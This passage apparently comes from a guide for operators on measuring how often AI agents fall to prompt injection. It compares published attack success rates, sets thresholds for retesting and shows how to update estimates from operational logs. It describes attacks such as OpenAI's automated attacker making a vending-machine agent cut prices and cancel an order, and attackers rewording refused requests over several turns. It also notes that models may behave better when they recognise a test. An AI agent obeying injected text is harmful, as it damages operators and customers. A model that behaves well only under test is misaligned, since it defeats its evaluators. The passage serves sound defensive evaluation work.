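The safeguards made far more difference in the browser, though the counting methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. An operator therefore needs the result for the interface and safeguards its agent will use. Anyone who builds an agent on the same model without Anthropic's browser safeguards should plan with the figure in the "off" column.

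The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%.

A success rate can change tenfold depending on what it counts. VentureBeat distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If 129 scenarios were attempted ten times each and six attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario, the success rate would be 0.5% of attempts but 4.7% of scenarios.

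OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 instead gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on connectors to outside services. Converting this score to an attack success rate would not make it comparable with Anthropic's results, because the attacks and the interface are different.

### Attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence can easily stop one particular attack without being robust. Developers can also train models on popular attack texts. Li and colleagues think many newer models have probably been trained on the standard attack text in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and they describe their own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models. An attack success rate near zero on either benchmark may therefore reflect only training on that text.

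OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it made the agent cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

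OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models since GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds is 0.7%, far below the 20.0% in Anthropic's card. The two tests use different kinds of injection, so some gap is expected. A model trained against one attacker should also do unusually well against it, so a test with unfamiliar attacks is needed to show how far the resistance extends.

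An attacker's persistence can change how models compare. Cisco tested 15 models as chatbots, without tools, using both single messages and longer conversations in which the attacker reworded refused requests. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the attack success rate was higher in conversations than on single messages for GPT-5.4 (24.7% versus 2.7%), but lower for Amazon's Nova Micro (30.9% versus 64.9%). Nova Micro's rate was therefore 24 times GPT-5.4's on single messages, but only about 1.25 times in conversations.

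Test tasks also differ from real ones. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They also object that AgentDojo plants instructions in the main text of a harmless person's website, where a real attacker could seldom write. AgentDyn puts them in an advertisement instead. The invented shop should write its own cases, with hostile text in the delivery notes that customers can edit and attack goals that would hurt the shop, such as changing prices. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than in normal use.

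### Which changes call for a new test

A test result describes one combination of model, settings, software and tasks. In Cisco's study, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation. Operators should repeat the relevant tests after:

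- a new model version, or a change to its reasoning mode or safeguards
- a change to the instructions or software around the model
- a new tool, permission or tool description
- a new source of untrusted text, or the addition of memory
- the publication of a new attack technique, even if nothing about the agent has changed

Dehghantanha suggests running such tests automatically before each release and blocking any version whose unsafe action rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for any type of attack. Cisco proposes holding a model back if the success rate of the most successful attacks rises by more than 3 points, and reviewing it manually if the attack success rates for single messages and conversations differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models Cisco tested exceeded that 15-point limit.

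A threshold of 2 percentage points needs a large test. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would often produce a difference that big. Reliably detecting a rise from 3% to 5% takes about 1,500 independent runs per version, though running both versions on the same cases can reduce that number.

For a rare failure, a threshold of 2 points is also too loose. A rise in the shop's rate from 0.1% to 2.1% would just pass, but would increase the expected number of harmful episodes from 2 a month to 42. A limit on the rate itself would catch this and would also prevent a series of small increases, each within the threshold, from adding up to a large one.

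### Updating the estimate in operation

Once an agent is in use, its monthly record can refine the estimate from testing:

updated rate = (prior failures + observed failures) ÷ (prior tasks + observed tasks)

The "prior" numbers treat the earlier estimate as if it came from a certain number of tasks. If the shop expected one harmful episode in 1,000 tasks and gave that estimate the weight of 1,000 tasks, it would start with 1 episode and 1,000 tasks. After a month with 6 harmful episodes in 2,000 tasks, the updated rate would be (1 + 6) ÷ (1,000 + 2,000) = 0.23%. The weight is a judgement, and it should be small if the test tasks differed much from the shop's real work. If the model changes, the shop should give the old record much less weight, because it comes from a different agent.

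The six episodes are only the ones somebody noticed. To estimate how many were missed, people can review a random sample of tasks that raised no alert. Finding one missed episode in a sample of 500 would suggest about four more a month. The estimate would be rough, but it would cast doubt on the shop's assumption that it detects 90% of incidents in time.

Operational records are more informative about ordinary mistakes than about attacks. A month without a successful injection may mean only that nobody tried one, so these records do not replace attack tests.

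Harmful episodes are also too rare to give an early warning. If the shop normally has two a month, chance alone would produce four or more in about one month in seven. Out-of-role actions are much more frequent: at 15 actions a task and a rate of 0.5%, the shop would normally see about 150 a month. A rise to 300 would be hard to explain by chance unless a few unusual runs had caused it. Dehghantanha recommends tracking this rate continuously, and a program can calculate it from the logs before anyone has confirmed harm.
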